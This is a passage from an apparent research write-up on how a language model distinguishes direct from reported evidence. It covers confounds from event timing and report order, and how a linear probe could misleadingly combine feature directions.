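Time and order could also explain an apparent effect of evidence type, because people witness an event as it happens and usually hear about it later. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Qwen3.5 27B's choices shifted by 52.3 percentage points depending on when an event took place and by 43.7 points depending on the order of the reports. The model nearly always identified the better of two unequal records, but in the main set of scenarios it never recognised that two records were equal. A test with only unequal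 records would not have revealed this weakness.

A probe could also combine rival categories. Suppose the model's activations contain one direction for "attributed" and another for "in view", each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Subtracting the second value from the first gives 1 for the harbour master's news and 0 or less for the other sentences in the table. A linear probe for "reported" could learn this subtraction and classify every sentence in the table correctly, even if the model had no separate representation of reports. It would misclassify "The captain says the ferry left, and I heard it go with my eyes shut", which also gives 1 although the speaker's evidence is direct.
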